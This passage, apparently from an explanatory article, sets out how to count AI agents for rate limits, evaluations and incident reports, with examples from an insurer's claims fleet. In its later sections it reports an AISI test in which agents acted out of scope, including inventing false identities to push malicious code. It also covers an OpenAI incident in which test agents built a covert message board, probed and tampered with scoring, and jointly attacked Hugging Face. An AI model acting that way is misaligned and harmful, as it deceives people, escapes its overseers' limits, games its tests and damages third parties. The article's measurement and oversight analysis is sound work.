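| 30 agents per human, not counting subagents | 20 main instances each give ten claims to ten subagents | One supervisor is responsible for 200 claims |

Merging claims into longer sessions doesn't always reduce concurrency. If each session handled two claims one after the other, the number of sessions started per day would fall from 3,840 to 1,920, but each would last twice as long, so by Little's law 200 would still be open at once. That number falls only if a session works on one claim while it waits for a reply about another. A limit on sessions started per day is easier to meet because handling claims one after the other is enough to reduce the total.

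The limit of 30 agents per human fails most clearly. The 20 main instances in the table are well within it, but their 200 subagents still need 400 minutes of attention an hour, and one person has only 60. Counting subagents too would give 220 agents and require at least eight supervisors. Operators may make such changes to save on repeated prompts, for example, without intending to weaken the limit.

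A cap works better if the insurer derives it from the staff on duty and fixes the unit being counted. If only six supervisors are on duty at a planned occupancy of 80%, they can provide 288 minutes of attention an hour. At one minute per claim, that supports 288 new claims an hour, or 144 open sessions with one claim each. Further claims wait until a supervisor has time. If the insurer later put two claims in each session, it would have to lower the cap to 72 sessions.

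### Limits on permissions, actions and computing power

If no agent has a certain permission, such as changing a claimant's bank details, the insurer can rely on that restriction however many agents are running. But when each session has a payout limit, the possible total grows with the number of sessions. If each session may pay out up to $2,000, the 400 sessions that start in a busy hour may pay out up to $800,000 in total. The insurer therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as one for each session.

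The same applies to limits on actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes. If the insurer gave every instance its own allowance of ten steps, a main instance and its two subagents could take 30 steps before a human intervened. With a shared allowance for the session, splitting the work among subagents would not allow any extra steps. The insurer can enforce a shared allowance because its records link each subagent to its session.

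A count of actions also needs a defined unit. A limit of 400 payments an hour means little if a command that pays 50 claimants counts as one payment. Counting each transfer to a claimant separately avoids this, and the total doesn't depend on how many instances share the work.

A computing budget for the whole fleet is also hard to get around by merging or splitting agents, since all of them draw on it. But the amount of computing agents use is only loosely related to harm. An agent can approve a fraudulent claim with very few tokens, while checking the invoices properly may take many, so a tight budget could lead the insurer to cut the checks first. The budget would also need regular revision, because the same money pays for more agents as models become cheaper to run.

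## Counting agents in an evaluation

Before adopting a revised motor prompt, the insurer wants to estimate how often agents using it will settle claims correctly. It runs the new set-up 20 times on each of 50 past motor claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Each run has a main instance and two subagents. The insurer could truthfully report that it tested one agent, 1,000 agents or 3,000, but only some of these numbers affect how reliable the result is.

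### What is the sample?

| What one counts | The insurer's test | Its part in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | Part of what the insurer is testing |
| Configurations (a model with its prompt, tools and settings) | 1 | What the insurer is testing |
| Tasks | 50 | The sample, drawn from all the motor claims it might receive |
| Runs | 1,000 | Repeated measurements, 20 for each task |
| Agents within the runs | 3,000 | Parts of the system that produces each result |
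| Actions | Several per run | Details of what happened in a run |

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also treat the configuration as the thing to test. They varied five features of a single agent, such as how much it was told about the task and how long it could work, which gave 432 configurations. Each configuration attempted each of four scientific tasks five times, for 8,640 runs. About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, so one run is a poor guide to how good a configuration is. Despite the number of runs, the study covers only four tasks.

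The number of models limits the conclusions in the same way. The insurer's test can't show that language models in general settle motor claims well, because its sample for that question is one model. Even 20 models are a small sample. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, statistical tests designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models.

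### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 subjects

Some of the 50 claims are harder than others. If a photograph shows the damage poorly, the agents may misjudge it in most of the 20 runs, and after the first few failures the rest add little information. Treating such repeated measurements as independent is an error that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, corrects for it:

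design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. If ρ is 0, the results of two runs on the same claim are no more alike than those of runs on different claims. If ρ is 1, all 20 runs on a claim have the same result, and 1,000 runs give only as much information as 50 independent runs.

Suppose ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 6.7, or about 149. If half the runs succeed, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 149), or 4.1 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give 1.6 points. The insurer can therefore expect the success rate on new claims to lie between about 42% and 58%, while the mistaken calculation gives 47% to 53%.

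The table shows other ways to design the test, with the same ρ and a success rate of 50%.

| Claims × runs per claim | Total runs | Effective sample | Standard error for new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 4.1 points |
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 3.9 points |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

With 50 claims, more runs cannot raise the effective sample above 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167. Adding claims helps much more, but someone has to establish the correct outcome of each. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the best number of runs per claim from the cost of preparing a claim and the cost of a run. If preparing a claim costs as much as 12 runs, the formula gives √(12 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about five runs per claim.

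A correlation of 0.3 is at the low end of what researchers have measured. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With a correlation of 0.744, the insurer's 1,000 runs would give about as much information as 66 independent runs.

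The mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues warn against treating repeated runs as independent, but one of their formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of runs. That formula would give the insurer 1.6 points, while another in the same paper gives the correct 4.1 because it separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs.

### What more runs can tell

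More runs do give a better estimate for the claims already in the test. If the insurer asks only how often the new configuration settles these 50 claims, the difficulty of the claims no longer adds error, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 points. In the programming test, Zhou and colleagues found that an interval calculated from all runs together was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones.

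*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, calls the two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". According to Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions. The insurer needs the generalized figure because it won't receive the same 50 claims again.

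Repeated runs also show how consistent the agents are. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per task were enough to estimate the correlation. But repeated runs can't reveal a weakness that none of the tasks exposes. Suppose the new prompt always mishandles claims involving a trailer, and these are 1% of motor claims. A random sample of 50 claims has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the insurer could then repeat the test on the same claims indefinitely without seeing the error. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure.

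To compare the new prompt with the old one, the insurer should run both on the same claims and calculate the difference in score for each claim. A hard claim lowers both scores, so the effect of its difficulty largely cancels out. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses this approach on 15 tasks, with five runs of each, and treats the task as the unit of analysis.

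### A team is one subject

The insurer has tested one system 1,000 times, and running 3,000 instances doesn't enlarge that sample either. In each run, a main instance and its two subagents work on the same claim and produce one decision, which counts as one result.

This remains true if the orchestrator starts two subagents for one claim and ten for another. How it decides the number is part of the configuration, and the number itself is something to record, like the running time. If the insurer instead runs the system with the number fixed at two, at four and at eight, it is testing three configurations, and comparing them can show whether extra subagents help.

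Sorting the runs by the number of subagents the orchestrator chose can't show whether adding subagents improves the decision. An orchestrator is likely to start more subagents for harder claims, so runs with ten might fail more often than runs with two even if every additional subagent helped.

The subagents can be the subjects if the evaluation is about them, for instance if it measures how often the invoice checker misses a forgery. But 20 checks of the same invoice are still repeated measurements of one task, so the design effect applies to them too.

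### Equal tokens, cost or time

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent. But a single agent could also benefit from extra calls, by reasoning for longer or by answering several times and taking the most common answer. A fair comparison therefore has to hold some resource equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six such resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools.

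Token use, cost and time can't all be equal at once. Subagents that run on a cheaper model may use more tokens for the same money, and subagents that work in parallel may finish sooner while using more tokens and money. If the insurer wants to limit its bill, it should compare systems at equal cost. If claimants are waiting, it should compare them at equal time. Comparing them at equal token use is more useful for finding out whether coordination itself helps, as long as all the systems use the same model.

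A comparison at "equal tokens" has to specify which tokens count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If the study had counted both, most of a team's total would have come from reading the same instructions several times, so it limited only the tokens that each system wrote. An insurer that pays for input tokens would still pay for that repeated reading.

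Communication also adds to the total. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and, after the first round, each reads the others' latest answers. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single question and answer, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers. With five agents, two rounds, and questions as long as answers (r = 0.5), that is 10 + 10 = 20. Comparing this debate with one answer, or even with five, would give the team more tokens.

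A single agent and a team don't always have to use exactly the same amount of the chosen resource to be compared. If the single agent uses no more than the team and does at least as well, coordination has brought no gain. To show a gain, the team has to beat a single agent that uses at least as much as the team does.

A report should give both token use and running time, because runs that use fewer tokens can take longer. In the benchmark that *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) examines, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent runs took longest. The two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show that using multiple agents reduces token use.

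### Do more agents do better?

Much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from comparing them with a single answer. In nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a team beat one answer from a single agent and a result for repeated sampling was also available. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. Across 14 combinations of models and benchmarks in one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it used only the answers the agents gave before debating.

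Yang and Shi tested teams that serve customers, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They used a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on policy. Both systems ran 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and business, and the study included about 7,950 conversations. The team's agents shared a limit on the tokens they could write, based on what the single agent had used.

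The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the study's basic checks and equally well in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

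These results may partly reflect a badly built team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The results also depended on which model played the customer. Replacing that model gave the team a 10-point advantage in the combination where the two systems had tied.

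Yang and Shi describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues that compared 260 configurations on tasks without a user. The study found that using a team improved results when a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of tasks and worsened them above that level. This threshold depends on an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for clustered data. The 45% figure is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many agents to use.

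Few studies vary the number of agents alone. *TodyComm* (2026) tested groups of 6, 10, 15 and 20 agents and found roughly stable accuracy, but some agents were adversarial, so the result is mainly about resisting sabotage.

In theory, a team can help when its agents see different evidence, because their messages can then add information about the answer. If every agent receives the same text, messages can't add information, although the extra computation may still help the agents use what they have. The insurer's subagents read different documents, so they could help if the main instance can't read everything itself. In practice, agents may fail to use the evidence they receive. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing among four options.

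### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. The two are easy to confuse in print, but can be very far apart. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Suppose two configurations each settle the claim correctly in half of their runs. Configuration A has a 50% chance of being right on each claim. Configuration B is always right on half the claims and always wrong on the rest.

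| | One attempt | Any of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Configuration B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator therefore has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Putting the overall success rate into the formula would give configuration B the same results as configuration A.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results that can be read in all three ways. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. It solved both if one success in ten is enough, and neither if all ten attempts must succeed. Its estimated chances of success in a single attempt were 60% and 30%.

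The relevant measure depends on whether someone can try again and recognise success. An attacker can keep trying until the attack works, so the relevant measure is how often at least one attempt succeeds. An insurance claimant receives one decision, and the insurer cannot easily tell which of ten decisions is right, so the single-attempt success rate matters more.

The number of attempts at forbidden actions depends on the size of the fleet. If each session has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making an unauthorised payment, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the insurer's 3,840 daily sessions will make one. A rate that seems low in a test of 50 claims can therefore lead to an incident almost every day.

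### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) described a cybersecurity test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI gave seven models internet access, turned off some of their safety filters, and set them to attack two simulated networks. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

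Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, which leaves 44 for the other five models. Only one affected run involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5.

| What one counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 ÷ 122 | 0.16 |
| Models that took such actions | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Affected runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
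| Affected runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Affected runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8.2% is correct for this test, but it is not the rate at which AI agents in general misbehave, because it depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all seven models had had the same number of runs and each had kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

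Several of the 19 actions occurred in the same run, so it would be wrong to divide 19 by 122 and report that 16% of runs were affected. OpenAI refers to "19 events", which could suggest 19 separate incidents. AISI states that they were not separate and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by "one agent (Mythos 5)". It is unclear whether "one agent" means a single run or the model in all its runs.

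The rates for individual models are more useful, but they are less certain than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions, accounts and files on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs may have been affected only because of an earlier one, and the published summary doesn't include enough information to identify them. If all 78 runs of the two models had been independent, and the models were equally likely to take such actions, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of the ten affected runs only about 1.7% of the time. With independent runs, that would be fairly good evidence of a difference between the models.

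The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 1 in 8 chance of taking none in nine independent runs.

The data are strong evidence that two models took unsanctioned actions under these conditions, and they suggest that Mythos 5 did so more readily. They don't give a rate for other tasks, since all 122 runs used two simulated networks, or for ordinary use, where the filters are on.

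Anthropic's review of its own tests shows how much the denominator matters. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems, a rate of 0.002%. AISI's 8.2% is almost 4,000 times as high, but the difference does not show which models are safer, because Anthropic counted intrusions in tests that should have had no internet access, while AISI counted runs with any out-of-scope action in a test that allowed internet access.

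### What to report

How an evaluation counts unfinished runs can change its result as much as the choice of unit. Wiedmann and colleagues scored only the runs that finished, which made up between 61.7% and 95.3% of runs, depending on the task. Mustahsan and colleagues counted runs that exceeded the time limit as wrong. If 61.7% of the insurer's runs finished and 80% of those were correct, its success rate would be 80% with unfinished runs excluded and 49% with them counted as wrong.

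Excluding a run is reasonable when it failed for a reason unrelated to the agent or the task, such as a server fault. When a run ended in such an error, Yang and Shi repeated it once and excluded it if it failed again. Zhou and colleagues lost five of 16,000 requests, all for the same problem and model, and removed that problem for every model so that all models faced the same test. Their published total is therefore 15,840 runs.

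A report on the insurer's test could look like this:

| Item | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| Unit | One run of the revised motor configuration, including its subagents, on one of 50 past claims |
| Number started | 1,012 runs: 20 for each claim, plus 12 retries |
| Number finished | 972, with another 25 that ran out of time and count as failures |
| Exclusions | 3 planned runs, because the server failed twice |
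| Retries | 12, each after a server fault and never after a wrong decision |
| Subagents | 2 in every finished run, or 1,944 in total, all on the same model as the main instance |
| Could runs affect one another? | No: each run had its own copy of the claims database, no shared memory and no internet access |

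## Checking a reported number of agents

The insurer can check its own totals against its log. People reading about someone else's agents usually have only a number, so they need to find out what it counts, how the publisher got it and what it leaves out. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good case to practice on because outside investigators explained most of their figures.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave one another messages. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation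 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives six figures that a reader could mistake for the number of agents.

### Six numbers from one incident

| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Runs launched for the tests | OpenAI, which withheld more precise details |
| About 1,300 | Transcripts the investigators reviewed | Two overlapping selections, of about 285 and 1,196 |
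| 1,196 | Transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mention messages on the main board | A text search |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the board from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July | Probably the 1,196 transcripts, rounded |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack | A language model's classification of the transcripts |
| 533 | Agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | The same transcripts |

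In all six, the basic unit is a run. Wijk and colleagues describe each transcript as the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. Many transcripts contain millions of tokens, and the investigators' software read them one context window at a time. Counting a new agent whenever the context was replaced would therefore give a higher total from the same files.

The text search matched transcripts containing the board's storage location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. A transcript could match even if its agent had only read the board, and one of the investigators' charts shows agents that had read it but not yet written anything. The claim that 1,200 agents exchanged messages may therefore slightly overstate the number of senders.

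The figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part. The classifier looked for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed passwords. Probably fewer agents got into the company's systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) states that all 700 "directly attacked" the company, which is narrower than the classifier's definition.

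The share of agents that joined the attack depends on the denominator:

- Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, 58% joined. Some of the others had stopped running before the attack began.
- Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for four hours, over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.
- Of all the agents launched, 3.5% joined if there were 20,000, and 0.8% if there were 90,000.

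The second figure is the most useful for predicting what an agent will do once it is in contact with a group that starts an attack. The third is better for estimating how often a run of this test ends in an attack. Applying the 90% to every agent on the board would give 1,080 attackers, far more than the 700 the investigators found. At least 167 of those 700 must have come from outside the 533, even if all 533 joined.

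The figures for the two models show how a change of unit can go unnoticed. An internal research model produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, produced 122. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. If the 5% refers to agents, about 35 of the 122 GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack (29%), compared with about 665 of the internal model's 1,074 (62%). If it refers to activity, neither share can be calculated.

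### Tracing 100 messages

A text search can find only the transcripts someone has collected. To check whether other agents had used the board, the investigators used the board itself as a second record, since OpenAI had stored it separately. They drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July and had AI agents search the transcripts for the moment each message was written.

The search found the exact action behind 93 messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, and for one it found nobody. (The investigators' table lists seven messages in the middle group, which makes 101 in total, so it contains a small error or counts one message twice.)

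Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The one failure in the sample of 100 is consistent with this and, taken alone, puts the true share above about 95% with 95% confidence, provided that the AI agents identified each message's author correctly. The transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some break off early and others lack stretches that were lost when an agent's working environment was reset. One message in the sample appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

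The investigators sampled from the board's ordinary messages, of which they had identified about 63,000, rather than from all of its about 1.2 million entries. Of those entries, 87% were fragments of some 5,900 files that the agents had cut into pieces, so a random sample would have consisted mostly of fragments from whichever agents shared the largest files.

Even so, covering 95% of the messages does not mean covering 95% of the agents. The known agents wrote about 50 messages each on average. If another 100 agents had each written one, they would account for less than 0.2% of all messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have only about a 15% chance of including any of theirs. The check therefore shows that a large group of unknown agents that post often is very unlikely, but it could easily miss a group that posts rarely, and it could not detect agents that only read the board.

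The check did expose a serious gap in an earlier collection. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their sample of messages included 15 about the attack, and they could trace only three of these to an author in that collection. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and a quarter of a larger sample of about 300. Using the first collection as a list of the attackers would have missed more than half of them.

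The final collection is incomplete because the agents also communicated in other places, although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the same software. The count also stops on 13 July, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board after that. The total of 1,200 therefore covers less than a week, and a count over the board's whole history would be higher.

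### Names the agents chose for themselves

The agents named themselves, and a count of names could have gone wrong in either direction. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program and the bug in its task. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of one of the agents' projects. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was a name, and that it usually meant a different agent, PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI withheld.)

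PHASEONE[big] and the founder have to count as two agents because they ran at the same time, even if one would count a successor that replaces its predecessor as the same agent. PHASEONE[big] had the same task as the founder and a larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it took over the research and assigned parts of it to hundreds of others. The handover resembles the insurer's long claims, in which a second instance continues from a summary, but the founder was still running later that day and tested a technique that others had developed.

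Other agents also shared tasks and called one another "exact duplicates". The names 23619B, 23619E and 23619F apparently combine one task number with different letters. A program that grouped agents by number would count these three as one. Counting every distinct name would instead count some agents twice, because they used a short alias inside a team and a longer name elsewhere.

Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent throughout. The fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to its author, and they concluded that each name usually belonged to the same agent throughout, with occasional mix-ups. On 13 July, one agent admitted to accidentally posting under another's name. Some agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 names had signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows that a message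 comes from a holder of the same key as before, but counting keys doesn't give the number of agents, because one agent can create several.

The agents' own recollections would have been no more reliable. After a reset returned one agent to an earlier state, it found messages that it had written but could not remember sending. Anyone who relied on agents to identify their own messages when counting them would have attributed those messages to someone else.

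The figure of 1,196 avoids most of these problems because it comes from files that OpenAI's software created, one for each run.

### 700 agents or one?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the agents as having built an organization. If they worked as a single body, a reader could reasonably count one attacker.

There is some evidence for that. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, often through other agents. Some agents also took risks that could benefit only other agents. They left behind small programs that, after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down, would report how the test was scored. Such a program could interfere with the scoring and make the agent that wrote it fail.

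Each agent still had its own task, budget and result. Many of the volunteers for risky experiments believed they had already seen a forbidden answer and would be disqualified, so they had little to lose. Minutes before submitting, the agent that invented the reporting programs removed its own because it considered the risk to its task too great. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

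The agents' reasons for joining also fit a group of agents with similar aims better than one agent with 700 parts. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, which each could use for its own task. Only 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check the AI's labels closely.

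It would also be a mistake to treat the 700 agents as independent, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and they read the same messages. After one agent reproduced a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Someone estimating how likely the next test is to end this way has therefore observed one attack, and the 700 decisions to join it are closer to repeated measurements of a single event than to independent observations.

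Several counts are therefore useful. The figure of 700 shows how widely the behaviour spread and how many runs an operator would have to stop or examine. An incident register should contain one entry, with the number of agents as a detail. For deciding what to withdraw from use, the relevant count is the number of models involved, which was two. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal one. Legal responsibility is the same whether the count is 700 or one, since the same company ran them all.

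### OpenAI's report and the newspapers

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to the Washington Examiner, it did not specify how many agents attacked Hugging Face, although the company called METR's figure accurate. OpenAI counts other things:

| Number | What it counts | Why it is not the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Models involved | Each model ran many times |
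| 22 | Administrator accounts that models had created in OpenAI's systems | One agent can create several accounts, and several agents can share one |
| 41 | Hugging Face server processes on which agents ran commands | One agent can reach many processes |
| 198 of 898 | Test tasks that no model had ever solved | Many agents can receive the same task |

OpenAI also shows how the rate at which agents participated in the board varied with the amount of reasoning they were allowed. To convert those rates into numbers of agents, we would need to know how many agents were launched at each reasoning level, but OpenAI has published only that there were tens of thousands overall.

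The report describes what four individual GPT-5.6 agents did to Hugging Face. These are examples, and the investigators' 5% figure suggests a total of about 35. Counting individually described cases therefore gives at best a minimum.

OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the incident to "OpenAI models". An earlier article, Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, attributes it to "an OpenAI agent". The Washington Examiner contrasts the figure of 700 with the "one or two agents" previously assumed. The number rose because earlier accounts had used "agent" loosely, before outside investigators had counted anything, and not because the attack had grown.

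Small changes of wording can also make an estimate sound firmer. The Jerusalem Post reported "more than 700" agents, while Wijk and colleagues wrote "roughly 700". A classifier can wrongly include agents as well as miss them, so the true number could be below 700.

### 1.5 million registered agents

OpenAI had a file for every run, but many public counts are based on registrations, which can be much easier to inflate. Moltbook, a discussion site meant for AI agents to post on and humans to read, opened in January 2026 and soon advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. In February, the security firm Wiz, which had found the site's database open to outsiders, reported that these agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

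Wiz also reported that nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could create them in a loop. The site had no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI, and a human could post as one. The 1.5 million was therefore a number of accounts, which could include agents that posted every day, agents that had never posted, and accounts with no agent behind them.

The average of 88 doesn't describe a typical owner. If one person had registered half a million accounts, the others would have averaged 59. The 17,000 owner accounts also give only an approximate number of people, because one person can open several.

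The total number of registrations also keeps growing when the number of running agents doesn't. If the insurer registered a new agent for every session and never deleted one, it would have 1.4 million registered agents after a year, but still only about 200 sessions open at midday.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur distinguished entities, the participants that actually exist in a network, from identities, the names under which they appear to others. If creating a new identity takes no effort, one entity can present as many as it likes. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

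Douceur showed that making each identity prove it has its own resources only limits how many identities one entity can claim. For example, every identity could be given one minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer the full minute. An entity with ρ times the computing power of the weakest participant that the test must admit can pass as ρ identities (rounded down), so one with 50 times the power can pass as 50. If the puzzles don't all arrive at the same time, the entity can solve them one after another and pass as any number.

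AI agents make the problem harder to define as well as to solve. One owner of 88 accounts may run a single program that posts under 88 names, while another may run 88 instances with separate histories and tools. The second owner runs 88 agents in the same sense that the insurer runs 200. But if the site lets agents vote on posts, each owner has 88 votes. A test of computing power might tell the two owners apart, but it wouldn't show whether the 88 votes reflect more than one person's instructions.

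A site could make mass registration harder by charging a fee, limiting registrations per owner or requiring each owner to prove who they are. To check an existing total, a reader can ask for the number of owners and the number of accounts active in a recent period. Neither number is exact, but both are harder to inflate with a script that only creates accounts.

### Estimating from two incomplete lists

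If nobody has a complete list of sessions but two incomplete lists exist, the total can be estimated by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how many sessions an operator started one morning. The serving software's log contains 800 sessions, the claims database contains 600, and 480 appear in both. Together the lists contain 800 + 600 − 480 = 920 different sessions. The investigator still doesn't know how many sessions, if any, are missing from both.

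The database contains 480 of the 800 sessions in the log, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all sessions, then its 600 entries are 60% of the total, which must be 1,000. In general,

estimated total = sessions in list A × sessions in list B ÷ sessions in both

which gives 800 × 600 ÷ 480 = 1,000. About 80 sessions are therefore missing from both lists. With lists of this size, the standard error is about 13, so the total should lie between roughly 975 and 1,025.

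That range covers only chance. It also depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists draw on the same set of sessions, and no session enters or leaves that set between them.
- Being in one list makes a session neither more nor less likely to be in the other.
- In at least one of the lists, every session has the same chance of appearing.
- The investigator can tell correctly which entries refer to the same session.

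Sessions of unequal length can easily break the second and third assumptions. Suppose 500 long sessions each have a 90% chance of appearing in each list, and 500 short sessions each have a 30% chance. Each list will contain about 600 sessions, and about 450 will be in both, so the formula gives 800 instead of 1,000. The short sessions that both lists tend to miss barely affect the result. A count of subagents would be especially prone to this error because subagents run for only a few minutes.

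Lists can also overlap too little. If one log records sessions that finished normally and another mainly records crashes, few sessions will be in both, and the estimate will be too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the investigator overlooked 24 of the 480 shared sessions because the two systems wrote their identifiers differently, the estimate would rise to 1,053.

A changing fleet violates the first assumption. Suppose someone lists the insurer's open sessions at noon and again at 12:15, and every session lasts exactly half an hour. Each list has 200 sessions. The 100 that started between 11:45 and noon are in both, so the formula gives 200 × 200 ÷ 100 = 400. But only 200 sessions were open at each time, and the two lists together contain 300 different sessions. The estimate is too high because the formula treats sessions that ended before 12:15 as sessions that the second list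 missed. If the second list were made at 12:30 instead, no session would be in both lists, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

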